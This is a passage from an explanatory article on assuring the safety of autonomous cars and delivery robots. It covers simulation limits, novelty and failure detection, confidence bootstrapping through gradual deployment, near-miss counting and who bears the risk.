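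But the tests covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. The researchers bypassed Autoware's perception system and gave the rest of the software the exact position of every object. The tests could therefore reveal bad decisions but not failures to detect objects. The delivery robots would do well in such a test even if they misidentified tram tracks as a footpath in camera images, because the simulator would supply the location of the tracks.

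Rare situations may also matter less than engineers tend to assume. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving driverless cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Simulators can probably reproduce much of that ordinary driving well. They are least helpful in a new place whose peculiarities nobody has modelled yet.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

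If engineers can't list every hazard, the system could at least use novelty detection to identify unfamiliar inputs, and slow down when it finds one. One common method measures how far an input is from the nearest training example and raises an alarm if the distance is large. Another estimates how probable the input is, given the training data.

Detecting unusual images requires a useful measure of the distance between images. Engineers compare the network's embeddings of the images, because comparing them pixel by pixel doesn't work. But the National Academies call networks "lazy" because they learn to represent only what their training task requires. If colour and shape are enough to tell paths from roads on the campus where a network is trained, it doesn't need to learn to represent the thin metal rails in a tram track. It may then give the track almost the same embedding as a footpath,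 in which case the detector won't flag the track as unusual.

Dietterich reports an experiment in which researchers trained a network to distinguish six kinds of objects in photographs and then showed it four other kinds. Training had moved the familiar kinds away from the centre of the network's internal space and away from one another. Most of the new photographs stayed near the centre and others landed among the familiar ones, so a detector could not easily pick them out as distant points.

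There is also a mathematical limit. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs, Q the distribution of new ones, and A the set of inputs that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate is P(A), and the rate of missed novelties is 1 − Q(A). Their sum is

1 − [Q(A) − P(A)] ≥ 1 − D,

where D is the largest difference between Q and P over all possible sets. If D is 0.9, a detector that raises false alarms on 1% of familiar inputs must miss at least 9% of new ones. If the network represents tram tracks exactly like footpaths, D is zero for any detector that relies on its representation. A detector with 1% false alarms will then miss 99% of the tracks, no matter how clever it is or how much campus data the company gives it.

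A large D does not make detection learnable either. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they are the same whatever novelty comes next. Unless the program learns to raise an alarm at everything, some possible novelty lies entirely outside its alarm set, and the program will miss that novelty every time. Learning can succeed only with an extra assumption about Q, for example that new objects lie at least a certain distance from familiar ones in the network's representation.

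Engineers usually test novelty detectors by holding back some known kinds of object and treating them as new. The National Academies accept this as a way to estimate error rates but warn that it assumes the held-back kinds are representative of future novelties, which nobody can check before deployment. More varied training data help, because a network that has learned to distinguish thousands of kinds of object represents more features. Dietterich considers this approach promising but says that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

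A related task is predicting failures in robots that handle objects. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a detector for robots whose networks turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It monitors the network's internal activity and tries to raise an alarm before the robot fails. The table compares VLA-TuG with two other methods. A score of 100 would mean catching every failure in time without false alarms, and guessing would score about 20 at most.

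| Detector | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new skill | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 39.0 | 47.6 | 25.8 |
| Earlier learned detector | 62.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| Distance from past failures and successes | 71.2 | 15.9 | 43.0 | 19.6 |

All three detectors got much worse on unfamiliar tasks. The distance method was the best of the three on familiar tasks in simulation but no better than guessing on a new skill, so a company that chose its detector by past performance would have picked the wrong one. On the real robot, even VLA-TuG was only slightly better than guessing on new tasks.

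Podolinsky and colleagues also checked whether a limit on false alarms still held after a change of task. Their method sets the alarm threshold so that false alarms and missed failures both stay within chosen limits, and gives no threshold if it can't support both. For most limits, it gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs. When it did give one, the false-alarm limit always held on familiar tasks, and held on new tasks in 40% to 86% of those runs, depending on the limit. Older methods always gave a threshold, but those thresholds kept false alarms within the limit on new tasks in at most 21% of runs. These percentages are rough because there were so few runs. When the method gives no threshold, the company learns before deployment that the detector isn't good enough.

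An alarm also has to lead to a sensible response. The National Academies suggest that a car unsure about a distant object should slow down to get a better look, and keep well away from a new object that might move. Waymo's car also slowed at the flooded road, but then drove into it.

### Starting small

To limit the damage from hazards it has missed, a company can start with a few vehicles and add more as evidence accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this confidence bootstrapping and work out how fast the company can add vehicles.

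They ask how likely the system is to get through a certain amount of further use without an accident, which is easier to answer than whether it meets some tiny failure rate. Let P be the assessor's initial confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, let q be the chance of an accident per delivery. After t safe deliveries, the probability of another s without an accident is

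[P + (1 − P)e^(−q(t+s))] / [P + (1 − P)e^(−qt)].

Nobody knows q, so the assessor uses the worst case, as in conservative Bayesian inference. With 90% initial confidence and a plan to make five times as many deliveries as so far, the worst case is a fault that would have caused 0.37 accidents on average up to now. Such a fault could easily have caused no accidents so far, but it has about an 84% chance of causing one in the next stage. The formula gives 94% confidence that the next stage will be free of accidents.

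The answer depends only on P and the ratio of future to past use. These are the initial confidence levels needed for 95% confidence in the next stage:

| Next stage, as a multiple of past use | Initial confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

If the delivery company is initially 50% confident that its robots have no dangerous fault in the port city, 1,000 safe deliveries there justify another 200. If the total keeps growing by a fifth at each stage, it will take about 35 stages to reach 600,000. With 82% initial confidence, the company could double the total at each stage and reach 600,000 in ten stages.

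The risks of the stages add up, though. Each stage may be at least 95% safe, but a company that starts with 50% confidence in its system's safety believes there is a 50% chance of a dangerous fault. If the fault exists and nobody finds it, it will eventually hurt someone.

Past use also supports a shorter period of future operation when a fleet is growing. Suppose past use justifies five times as much further use. With a fixed number of robots, two safe months support another ten. If the company adds robots at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time, and a safe year supports only about another year and a half. Bishop and colleagues give an example in which a factory quadruples its output after five years, and the period covered by the evidence immediately falls from 7.2 years to 4.5. A company can avoid such a drop by expanding more gradually.

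The calculation assumes that the vehicles keep working in the same environments and making the same kinds of trips, so it can't justify a move to a new city. It also needs some initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault, which Bishop and colleagues find more plausible for a heavy truck in a mine than for a car on public roads. Such confidence can be badly misplaced. They note that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

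A small initial deployment also reveals rare hazards slowly. If a fault injures someone once in 100,000 deliveries on average, there is a 99% chance that it will injure no one in the first 1,000.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies that test automated driving, found that they decide whether to release a system by combining test results, requirements, benchmarks and engineering judgement, with no universal threshold. If the evidence is too weak for a full release, the companies may restrict where the system operates, collect more data or redesign it.

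### Design that never finishes

Dietterich argues that the design of a system in a changing world is never finished. Engineers make a system robust against the hazards they know about, but to save cost and weight they tend to leave little margin beyond that, so the design can be fragile when a new hazard appears. Dietterich wants companies to keep the whole design process ready, including its tools, models and records of past choices, so that engineers can resume it as soon as something unexpected happens.

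This requires noticing trouble before it causes harm, and Dietterich proposes counting anomalies and near misses. Some near misses are hard to detect. Suppose a car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps aside, so the car records a distance of two metres and no problem. To count this as a near miss, the system has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

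The campus robots may have had thousands of such encounters, because students there step aside without looking up. If the company had logged and counted them, it would have known before any move to the port city how much the robots' safety depended on the people around them.

Language models can help sort recorded failures. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, used one model to explain robot failures from video and a second to group the explanations into failure modes. The first model's explanations agreed with those of experts for 76% of 100 simulated failures and 57% of 30 real ones. That is accurate enough to help engineers decide what to look at first, but the method can only group failures that have already happened.

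Continual redesign conflicts with bootstrapping because each repair changes the system on which the earlier evidence was collected. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* mentions later work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that uses some evidence from before a change to assess the changed system, assuming the change was an improvement. Waymo's repeated repairs for closed lanes are a reason to demand good evidence that a change was an improvement.

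### Who bears the risk

In a gradual deployment, a company learns about some hazards by exposing people to them. Passengers choose to get into a robotaxi, but pedestrians and road workers have no choice about being near one, and they don't share in the profits. The company doesn't need their consent to test a new driving program around them, as it would to test a new drug on them.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues consider bootstrapping inevitable, because any claim of safety made before deployment has a real chance of being wrong. Bootstrapping here means deploying a system gradually and building confidence in its safety from how it performs. If they are right, the alternatives are to deploy on a large scale immediately, which is worse, or never to deploy.

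If a new system is safer than what it replaces, never deploying it also harms people. This is a strong argument for deploying robotaxis on city streets, given Waymo's record there. It was weaker when the first cars went out, because nobody knew whether they would be safer than human drivers. It is weaker still for the delivery robots if they replace couriers on foot, who rarely injure anyone.

Even if some risk is unavoidable, a regulator could decide how much is acceptable instead of the company, because Bishop and colleagues' method takes the acceptable risk as an input. The regulator could also stop the expansion after a serious failure and require the company to report near misses. It could set a stricter limit for people who can't easily get out of the way, such as road workers behind a line of cones.

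Gradual deployment limits the harm only when a single failure does limited damage. A robot stuck on a tram track blocks one street, but a learned system controlling a chemical plant could cause a disaster the first time it fails, even if it runs in only one plant.
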